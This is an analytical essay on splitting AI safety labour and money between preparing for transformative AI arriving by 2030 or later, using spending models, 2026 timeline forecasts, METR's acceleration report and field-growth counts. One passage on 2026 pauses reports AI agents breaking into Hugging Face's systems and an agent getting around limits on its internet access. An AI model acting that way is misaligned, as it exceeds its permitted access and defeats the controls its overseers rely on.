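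These guesses fit into the formula. Let a year of present work for late arrival be worth g years of later work, and set t to 0. The share for early arrival becomes q(1 + sK/g). With q at 0.2, K at 9 and s at 1, the results are as follows:

- If g is 0.1, as Ord guessed for direct research, everyone should work on early arrival.
- If g is 10, his guess for growth, early arrival should get 38%.
- If g is 100, his guess for the best early movement-building, early arrival should get 22%.

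So on his figures, direct research on late arrival should wait, while recruitment for it should take about three fifths of present labour. The recruitment figure is hard to take literally, because a field in which three people out of five recruited would soon run out of recruits. A multiplier of 10 is surely too high as an average over that much labour. Even so, the choice of project matters a great deal, because postponing late-arrival research does little harm on these assumptions, while postponing all preparation for late arrival could do a lot.

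Ord's advice also depended on the forecasts of its time. The Future of Humanity Institute had surveyed 174 experts, and their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the sample. With 25 to 35 years apparently left, Ord recommended spending a decade mostly on course-setting, self-improvement and growth, then doing more direct research in later decades. That first decade ended in 2024, and his own median is now 2038, so the essay gives much less reason to postpone direct research today.

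Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report partly answers Ord. He argued that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do some direct work immediately, because AI might come before the growth has produced results. An unforeseen event could also ruin a long plan, or another catastrophe could make it pointless. But for late arrival he largely accepted the order Ord proposed, and concluded that direct work for that case is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work.

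### Whether work on early arrival keeps its value

Some people argue that work aimed at early arrival carries over better than work aimed at late arrival. They point to research on overseeing AI systems or understanding their internal workings, US regulation, and better safety practices at AI companies, all of which could still be useful in 2040.

Work aimed at late arrival helps little if transformative AI arrives early, because a project that takes fifteen years can't help within four. How much work aimed at early arrival helps if AI arrives late depends on how fast safety work goes out of date. The clearest danger is that developers will replace today's language models with a very different technique.

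Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer quantified this in a spending model published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of that time would still be useful if human-level AI arrived in 2050, which implies that the research loses roughly 3% to 12% of its value a year. Their model assumes a 3% annual loss for research. For influence over AI developers it assumes 25%, because the companies that listen today may lose their lead.

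After twelve years at those rates, about 70% of the research would remain if it decayed slowly and 24% if it decayed fast, but only 5% of the influence would remain. With these as the values of t, and s at 0.1, early arrival's share of present labour would be 100%, 50% and 40% respectively. Cook, who supplied the estimates, said he had thought about each for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer, so the spread is more informative than any single figure.

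Researchers may be able to switch between work on early and late arrival more easily than they can reuse their results. Delaney thinks switching from early to late is easier than the reverse, because if AI takes longer there is time to make a new plan. He finds the arguments for focusing on early arrival slightly stronger overall, and suggests planning for the date by which one sees roughly a 30% chance that transformative AI will have arrived.

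*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) points out that how people prepare for late arrival also matters. A master's degree and a research project aimed at late arrival both lose value as the field grows, but the project also requires guessing what AI systems will look like, while someone with the degree can wait and see.

### How fast to spend money

A foundation can save money in 2027 to spend in 2040, but a researcher cannot save working hours in the same way. For a funder, deciding whether work on late arrival can wait therefore means deciding how much to spend each year, which Cook and Corlouer set out to calculate.

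They imagined a single funder in control of all the money that effective altruists had set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion. Every year the funder divides it between research, influence over AI development, and savings. The savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually. The stock of research, R, includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. With the default estimates, it changes each year by

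m^0.3 − 0.03R

where m is the year's spending on research. Because of the exponent, doubling the spending produces only 23% more new research. Influence has more steeply diminishing returns and decays faster, and it becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

Research and influence together make up what the model calls preparedness. An S-shaped curve converts preparedness into Q, the probability of success. Early progress achieves little on this curve, then each step helps a lot, and finally the gains level off. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

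U = ∫ Q(T) × p(T) × e^(−0.02T) dT

Here T is the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) arrives, and p(T) is its probability density. The last term discounts success by 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes or surprises that would make the work useless.

The table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean 25%, 10% and 4% chances of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

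| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the discounted probability of success by 39% if the median arrival date was 2030 and the difficulty was medium. The gain was less than 2% if the median was 2050 and the problem was hard.

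A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is likely by 2030, but a reason to save if AGI is likely to come later, because the funder can then wait until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

But in this model, pessimism alone seldom justifies betting on late arrival. Someone who expects AGI around 2030 should save for later only if the present chance of success is very low (0.1% in the paper's example) but can rise steeply within a few decades, other catastrophes are unlikely, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 should still spend fast if research cannot replace influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive.

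Cook later ran a version with ranges instead of single estimates for nearly all the inputs. The best constant rate was then 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best choice was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary.

Cook and Corlouer also found that faster spending was better when research was highly serial, which surprised them and which they left for later work. Faster spending was also better when there was a warning period shortly before AGI, in which the funder knows the date and can spend some of what is left. With six months' warning and a tenth of the money spent in that time, the discounted probability of success was 36% higher than with no warning.

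The model also does not explicitly include safety research by anyone outside the funder's control, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness, especially for late dates. The K in the formula above consists largely of such research. If governments and companies will do most of the work in the 2040s, a dollar saved for that decade is worth less than the model implies, so the model probably understates the case for spending early. It does not explicitly include safety research done by AI systems either.

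The collapse of FTX soon made the budget out of date as well. Cook and Corlouer had attributed $32 billion of wealth to effective altruists, and about half of it, $17 billion, belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. A much smaller budget lowers the recommended spending rate, because a funder with little money does better to save until it can spend enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

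Another of their models is closer to Ord's question. A community has a stock of capacity, such as people, skills and trust, which grows if left alone. It can use up some of that capacity on direct work, which soon loses its value. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the community should use at most about 3% of its capacity a year on direct work in the near term. If the median is 2030, it should use 5 to 10%. In every case the heaviest use comes after the most likely date of AGI. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk post found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it refuted the model. The late peak follows from the assumption that capacity grows by 40% a year at first and 20% in the long run, faster than the chance of AGI declines. Few movements grow that fast for decades, so his doubt seems fair.

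*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model, in which all donors act as one and choose a spending rate once a decade. Money left after AGI arrives still has some value, so the donors have a reason not to spend everything beforehand. In both models, earlier arrival means faster spending, but neither covers how to divide a given year's budget between projects for early and late arrival.

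### Whether a robust plan makes the question unnecessary

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people give the date of arrival far too much attention. In *Enough about AI timelines*, she argued that a plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if it changes with every new forecast. She had seen people abandon projects that might pay off most in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. She thought they were wrong to count only projects completed by the median date and to ignore what a project achieves before it is finished.

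In terms of the formula, Elmore claims that t is close to 1 for the best projects. If she is right, there is little need to choose between preparing for early and late arrival, because the same work serves both. Her example is the campaign to pause AI development.

Several replies argued that timing matters even for this campaign. One reader asked whether an alarming but survivable AI accident would come in time to change public opinion, and how quickly the campaign should use up its staff and money. David Kristoffersson cited Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too soon might spoil the chance of getting one later, when AI is improving extremely fast and a pause would matter most. Elmore answered that nobody can time such a push, and that campaigning builds political capital instead of using it up. Another reader agreed with her, observing that American presidents who get laws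 through Congress tend to gain influence by doing so. But that is evidence about politicians who win, and a campaign that keeps losing may not benefit in the same way.

Dates matter for other work. One reply noted that someone who expects transformative AI before January 2029 has good reason to specialise in persuading Republicans, whereas after that date the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency. David Manheim partly agreed with Elmore. He wrote that if the world needs a policy against mass unemployment or extinction, it needs the same policy whether it has five years or seven, though the politics may differ.

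*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), a follow-up to the spending model, gives some idea of how much a forecast has to change before it matters. It compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. For a funder unsure which to believe, a shift in confidence of less than 10 percentage points, or even one from 40% to 60%, made little or no difference to the value of the best plan. But a funder who went from almost certain of the later forecast to almost certain of the earlier one gained about 40% by changing plans, and a funder who made the opposite correction gained about 20%.

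In Cook's discussion of his full results, the largest gains go to people who were wrongly confident of early arrival, particularly when safety is hard. This suggests that expecting AI too early is the worse mistake, contrary to the simple argument for early arrival. Cook was less sure of these results than of the original model.

Elmore therefore seems right about monthly revisions but wrong about changes of a decade. Benjamin Todd took much the same position in his reply to her. He thought forecasts had moved enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans, and that general movement-building had become less attractive relative to direct work on AI. He still wanted many people to build skills and organisations into the 2030s, because he believed this could multiply their influence about tenfold.

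Cook also found that funders in 2022 had little reason to worry about the date, because the community should have been spending much more even if the later forecast was right.

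## Forecasts of early and late arrival

The calculations above used probabilities from 2015, when Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought early arrival was about 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. If "early" means by the end of 2030, forecasts from 2026 imply ratios from under 0.2 to over 2. Hardly any forecasters publish the probabilities of both early and late arrival. Most publish a median and perhaps a range, which sometimes gives a fair estimate of the ratio and sometimes only an upper or lower bound.

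### Ratios implied by the forecasts of 2026

Ord forecasts transformative AI itself, while others forecast events that are easier to define. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Broad timelines* describes his spring 2026 distribution. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's newest forecast, dated 10 November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose dates tlevin largely adopts, forecasts the full automation of AI R&D.

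The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) between 20 April and 11 May. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), which compares definitions of AGI, reports that the institute's definition requires a system to beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. By July, about 1,900 people on the prediction website Metaculus had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive. The ratios in the table were calculated for this report.

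| Forecast | Published figures | Ratio of early to late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, early 2026 | About 20% within five years, median 2038, 10% beyond a century | 0.3 to 0.7, probably about 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | 28% by January 2029, median 2030, at least 10% after 2050 | At least 1.25 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 | At least 0.9 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows AI | At least 0.5 to 1.9, depending on the author |
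| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Median 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Not calculable, probably below 0.4 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Median October 2032 | Not calculable, probably somewhat below 1 |

Ord gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years, by early 2031, which roughly covers early arrival. His total by 2050 must lie between 50% and 90%, and a smooth curve through his figures puts it at about two thirds. That range limits his ratio of early arrival to arrival between 2031 and 2050. Greenblatt's dates imply about a 48% chance before 2031 if the probability rises evenly between them. If he left 15% for after 2050, his ratio would be about 1.3.

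The AI Futures Project's 35–65% covers only the time before 2028. The limits in the table therefore assume no chance of arrival from 2028 through 2030, though the project's forecasters surely see some. A forecast of 70% by the end of 2030 and 5% after 2050 would give a ratio of 2.8.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the panel's probability of AGI before 2100 at 80%. The median arrival year, if AGI arrives before 2100, is 2050, so the probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%. That median does not determine how much of the 40% falls before 2031. If 5 percentage points do, the ratio of the probability before 2031 to the probability from 2031 to 2050 is 0.14 (5 to 35). If 10 do, the ratio is 0.33 (10 to 30).

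Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Ord reports that the combined answers had 80% intervals running from years to centuries, which is too wide to put any limit on the ratio. By contrast, Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. That would make the ratio at least 1.9 for AGI as Legg defines it.

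These differences substantially affect the division of labour. If nine units of labour are still to come, a tenth of which can replace work not begun now, and nothing carries over, the formula from the previous section assigns early arrival 23% of present labour at a ratio of 0.14, 54% at Ord's ratio of 0.4, and all of it at any ratio above about 1.1.

### Different events under the same name

Part of the disagreement disappears once people specify which event they are forecasting, because one person's views can give different ratios for different events. Greenblatt gave dates for the automation of AI R&D and also estimated when important decisions will fall, an estimate tlevin used to judge the master's degree. He put 15% of the decisions' importance before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, and 40% after 2036. Spreading the 25% evenly puts 27.5% of the total before 2031. If half of the 40% falls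 after 2050, the ratio is about 0.5, less than half the 1.3 for automation.

Forecasts for coding milestones are earlier still. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Halstead gave a 60% chance of this by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He forecast that getting from there to an AI that beats top experts at everything could take anywhere from months to more than five years. An automated coder that arrives in 2029 could therefore lead to transformative AI before or after 2030.

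Some forecasts don't specify what event they predict. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee complains, gives no definition that anyone could use to score it a year later.

Forecasters also disagree about how AI will develop, not only about definitions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast the same event, AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians differed widely. Ord's median is eight years later than Kokotajlo's, although Ord's threshold isn't obviously harder to reach. AI could perhaps meet it, by taking over the world or doubling the speed of science, without matching the best experts at virtually everything, as Kokotajlo's threshold requires. Ord thinks a brilliant system might still need years of practical experience before it could do senior jobs, and that AI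 may need conceptual breakthroughs that more computing power will not supply.

### Trends in AI progress

Many forecasts rest on a trend from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. The trend tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls values above 16 hours unreliable, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May, so the trend can't show whether progress has sped up since then.

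Nobody knows what task length would amount to an automated coder, so in August the AI Futures Project turned to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simplest model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the automated coder in spring 2028. Based on a METR study of programmers, he regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable starting uplift. From there, growth would take 44 months, and the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030.

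The date falls after 2030 only if the doubling time is also longer than Kokotajlo thinks. So this trend is good evidence for early automation of coding, if growth stays exponential. It is much weaker evidence about transformative AI.

#### Evidence that progress has doubled in speed

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks inside the company. Its main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

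In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) examines what a doubling implies. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

1. Progress depends on computing power for training and on better algorithms. Since growth in computing power had not accelerated, algorithms must have been improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have made labour about 4 to 9 times as productive.
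3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the present gain in labour at perhaps 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

If better models speed up research further, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the reports from staff very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into a gain for the company.

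The doubling is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. On that index the speed-up was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

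Other companies' data suggest a slower pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with the work that OpenAI and Google give their models. Tasks inside companies are messier than benchmark tasks, and the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. METR and Naam could both be right, about different companies and different kinds of task. Naam's evidence is more relevant if transformative AI needs competence at messy work, and METR's is more relevant if it only needs AI that is good at AI research, where a program can check many of the results.

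A rough calculation shows how faster progress would change a late forecast. Ord's median is about eleven and a half years after November 2026. If the remaining progress would take that long at the old pace, it would take until early 2035 at 1.4 times that pace and until 2032 at twice the pace. Only a lasting speed-up of about 2.8 times would bring his median to the end of 2030. A steady doubling of the pace alone would leave his ratio below 1, and the case for a much higher ratio depends on the speed-up continuing to grow. The recalculated dates may also be too early, because a faster pace may not proportionally shorten the wait for an unforeseen breakthrough.

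### How far to trust surveys, models and extrapolations

Surveys show what informed people believe about when transformative AI will arrive and how widely they differ. They are weaker evidence about the actual date, because respondents may have given the question little thought and may interpret the definition differently. In Grace's surveys, the expected time until full automation fell by about 30% in one year.

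Recent track records give some reason to adjust survey forecasts toward earlier arrival. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. These results count somewhat against the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050. But Todd tested near-term predictions, and a person can underestimate next year's benchmark scores while being right that the last obstacles will take decades.

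Readers can see which assumption in a model produced the date, but one bad assumption can still ruin the forecast. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's and Tom Davidson's earlier models. Their estimates of spending and the price of computing power were close, but both models used an assumption that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%.

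The AI Futures Project was similarly surprised within three months. Its August update reached similar dates for an automated coder by three methods, based on task length, coding uplift and company revenue, and the authors found the agreement somewhat encouraging. Yet even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. After that report, all the authors expected a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027, although Lifland's median had been about 2030.

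The November update uses several methods too, and most of them point to 2027 or the first half of 2028. The methods share much of their evidence, namely METR's estimate and Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long expected rapid progress, puts the probability of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

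Forecasts can also move in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was once 2027, then moved later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A planner who recalculated the division of labour after each update would have changed it several times in two years.

### The case for a wide distribution

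Ord responds to this disagreement by recommending that people spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. He argues that someone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see the matter more clearly, although between equals that should happen about half the time. No single person can judge all the evidence and rules of thumb that people from different fields bring. Even Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting early arrival, had an 80% interval in spring 2026 that ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

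Ord thinks much of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. Some people stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, others that it will more likely take ten or twenty, and Ord believes both claims.

Some people who expect early arrival reply that they have already considered other experts' views and changed their own forecasts only a little. This reply is a good one if they have examined evidence that the others have not. Anthropic's staff, for example, know what METR had to leave out. But they also work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of their confidence comes from what they have seen.

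Even if Ord is right, the width of a distribution doesn't by itself determine the ratio of early to late arrival. His distribution and Kokotajlo's are both very wide, yet their ratios differ by a factor of at least two. Somebody who trusted them equally could average their probabilities. If Kokotajlo's curve is read as 52% before 2031 and 86% by 2050, which is plausible, the averages are about 36% for early arrival and 40% for late arrival, a ratio of 0.9. That is probably a better starting point than either man's ratio, although they forecast slightly different events and both wrote before METR's report.

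Ord uses the width of the distribution to advise different groups. He says governments, universities and civil society should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it, and he thinks they now give it too little. A minister who hears that experts disagree may feel free to pick the most convenient date and ignore a substantial chance of early arrival.

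Ord suspects the opposite fault in people who already work on AI risk. They hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He sees many more appeals for work on very early arrival than on late arrival, but acknowledges that the full portfolio of work is hard to know. Appeals are also a poor measure of what people do. One reader objected that researchers working on problems other than alignment often assume, without saying so, that there will be time to use their work, and almost never explain how anyone would solve those problems if AI came early. The reader proposed delaying AI.

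### Slowing AI changes the probabilities

So far the equation has treated p as something safety workers can only estimate, but p depends on how fast people choose to develop AI, and some safety work aims to change that choice. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress, so anyone using them in the equation has to allow for the chance that somebody does. The author above puts 70% on early arrival and 25% on late arrival. If there is a one in four chance of a slowdown that turns every early arrival into a late one, the probabilities become 52.5% and 42.5%, and their ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.2.

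#### Calls to slow down and the pauses of 2026

An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, and proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

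Security failures had already led companies to pause some work before the essay. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

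None of this slowed the field for long. *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released a new model, Astra 6.2, by the end of November and had proposed a measure of training progress that companies could use to agree on a pace. Anthropic completed a training run in September or October, around the time of Amodei's essay. The blog post *2027* reports that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors on 28 October that he expected AI to speed up the company's model development further over the next year. Calls to slow down became more urgent after METR's report. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, asked for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, and Lifland and colleagues asked for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

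Short pauses hardly affect the ratio of early to late arrival probabilities. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo put 35% on arrival in the four years from January 2029, or about 9% a year. If every developer stopped for two months, about 1.5 percentage points would move from before the 2030 cutoff to after it. A pause at one company would move less, since its rivals would continue. The company may still use the time to fix a security hole, but that is a different benefit from postponing transformative AI by years.

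#### When buying time is worth more than research

Some people argue that anyone who expects early arrival should try to delay AI instead of doing safety research, because researchers will probably not solve alignment in only a year or two. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027.

The equation shows what this argument needs. Let a be the chance of success if AI comes early and b the chance if it comes late. Suppose that a year of campaigning turns a fraction f of early arrivals into late ones, and that success is worth the same in both cases. The campaign then raises the overall chance of success by

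p(E) × f × (b − a)

A year of research aimed at early arrival raises it by p(E) × c(E). Since p(E) appears in both, it cancels, and campaigning is better when

f × (b − a) > c(E)

A higher probability of early arrival makes buying time and research on early arrival more valuable in the same proportion, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer buying time. The case for buying time is stronger when the chance of success is much higher with late arrival than with early arrival, or when there is too little time for research to achieve much. In the invented example near the start, a team's research added 0.03 percentage points to the chance of success. If late arrival raises that chance by 30 points, the team would do more good by campaigning only if it could turn more than one in a thousand early arrivals into late ones. If the difference is 5 points, it would need to turn more than six in a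 thousand.

Nobody has measured f. Time is also a problem for campaigners, because a law or treaty can take years, although the events of 2026 show that a frightened company can stop some of its training almost at once. A slowdown could make things worse if computing power accumulated during it and several developers raced ahead as soon as it ended. In that case, b would be lower for arrivals that the slowdown had delayed. A slowdown could also go better than its advocates expect, because investors might put less money into AI once they believed the limits would last.

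The formula leaves out one benefit of delay. Moving transformative AI from 2027 to 2030 would not change the ratio, because both dates count as early, but it would give everyone preparing for early arrival about three more years. For anyone who takes the November forecasts seriously, that extra time may be the most valuable benefit of a slowdown. It would also help the research that campaigners are inclined to abandon.

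## How much work each scenario will receive

Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model favoured early arrival mainly because his colleagues' median guess was that the safety problem would receive ten times as much work if AI came late. Data on how many people work in the field, and how fast that number is growing, now allow a better estimate, closer to six times. That estimate is less certain because AI systems have begun to do some of the research.

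### People and money

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) counts about 600 people in technical safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 count. He listed the organisations he knew of and guessed the number of full-time staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work.

The table groups the entries in his lists.

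| Employer | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Government bodies in the UK, US and EU | 50 | 85 | 135 |
| All others, mostly non-profits and university groups | about 460 | about 395 | about 855 |
| Total | about 600 | about 500 | about 1,100 |

These numbers are probably too low. Readers were surprised to see only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and one thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40. McAleese had counted only teams that work on safety full time, and he agreed that including staff who sometimes work on it could raise the total considerably. Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, thought he had missed dozens of organisations. His estimates for past years also rose between the two surveys, which led a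 third reader to suggest that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100% higher. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* cites the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for a figure of "several thousand people", which includes researchers at AI companies and universities.

The field's growth rate matters more than its size when comparing early with late arrival, because an undercount by a constant factor cancels out. McAleese fitted growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for other staff. But his fit assumes that every organisation has had as many staff since its founding as it had in 2025, so it counts growth from new organisations but not growth within existing ones. For example, it assumes that DeepMind has had 30 safety researchers since 2010. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI that year.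 Growth from 30 to 600 in a decade is about 35% a year. Comparing McAleese's two surveys gives 26% for technical staff and 40% for the whole field, though some of that increase comes from a more thorough search.

Forethought's range of 10 to 25% a year describes the effective altruism community, which only partly overlaps with the AI safety field. A growth rate of 20% a year seems a fair middle estimate for the next few years, but it could easily be too high for the next twenty. Research on making AI more capable may be growing faster still. A comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it is growing 30 to 40% a year, based on the number of machine-learning papers and the size of the leading companies.

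Money is harder to compare, because companies and governments pay many of these people from budgets that also cover other things. Cook and Corlouer estimate that effective altruists spent at most 3% a year of about $4 billion, which gives a rough figure of at most $120 million for philanthropy in 2022. That is no more than $300,000 for each of the 400 people in McAleese's count for that year. At that cost, 1,100 people would need up to $330 million a year. This figure leaves out most of the computing that safety teams use inside AI companies, and it includes people whose employers are not charities.

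### How the present effort divides

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much current work prepares for early arrival and how much for late arrival, but McAleese's staff counts by category give some indication. The active groups in agent foundations, which studies the theory of goal-directed systems and may take decades to become useful, had about 8 staff in 2025. The Alignment Research Center, which also does theory, had 4, bringing the total to 2% of technical AI safety staff. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test current AI systems, had about 100 in total.

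That fits Ord's suspicion that people in the field already lean towards early arrival, but it is weak evidence because most of the other technical staff do work that could help in either case. Somebody who studies how language models work internally may be preparing for 2028 or may just like the subject. A university group that publishes papers on this year's models also trains doctoral students, so part of its effort helps prepare for late arrival whatever its papers are about.

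### Turning growth into a ratio

Suppose N people work on safety now and their number grows continuously at a rate g. After t years there are N × e^(gt) of them. Adding up their labour from now until AI arrives in year T gives

N × (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

N and the division by g cancel in the ratio of new work between two dates. The early period ends in late 2030, four years from now, and the middle of the late period is fourteen years from now. With 20% growth, the later date gets (e^2.8 − 1) ÷ (e^0.8 − 1), or about 13 times as much new work as the earlier one.

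This overstates the difference because past work also helps in both scenarios. A field that has always grown at rate g has accumulated N ÷ g person-years of work, which at 20% growth equals five years of labour at its present size. Including this past work makes the total N × e^(gT) ÷ g, so the ratio between dates ten years apart is e^(10g).

Using a single date for each period is also a simplification, since AI could arrive at any time within it. The last column therefore treats every date in a period as equally likely. It averages the value of an extra unit of work across those dates instead of averaging the totals, as in the correction to Cotton-Barratt's ratios.

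| Growth per year | New work only, 14 years against 4 | With past work | With past work and dates spread over each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 13 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 19 | 12 | 8.6 |

So a ratio of about 6 is a better estimate than 10 if the field keeps growing at 20%. With Cotton-Barratt's relevance ratio of 1.5, direct work on early arrival is then more valuable if early arrival is more than about a ninth as likely as late arrival. At 10% growth, that threshold rises to about a quarter. Ord's probabilities make early arrival about 0.4 times as likely as late arrival, which is above both thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's probabilities may be above only the first, depending on how much of the panel's probability falls before 2031.

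#### If the field stops growing or shrinks

Twenty per cent growth for fourteen years would increase the number of people from 1,100 to 18,000, which is believable for a problem that governments take seriously. After twenty-four years there would be about 134,000. The next table shows how slower growth or a loss of staff would change the 7.4 in the middle of the previous table.

| What happens to the field | Ratio of late to early total |
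|---|---|
| Grows at 20% throughout | 7.4 |
| Levels off after ten years at about 8,000 people | 6.0 |
| Loses half its staff now, then grows at 20% | 5.4 |
| Loses half its staff at the end of 2030, then grows at 20% | 4.2 |
| Shrinks by 10% a year after 2030 | 2.3 |

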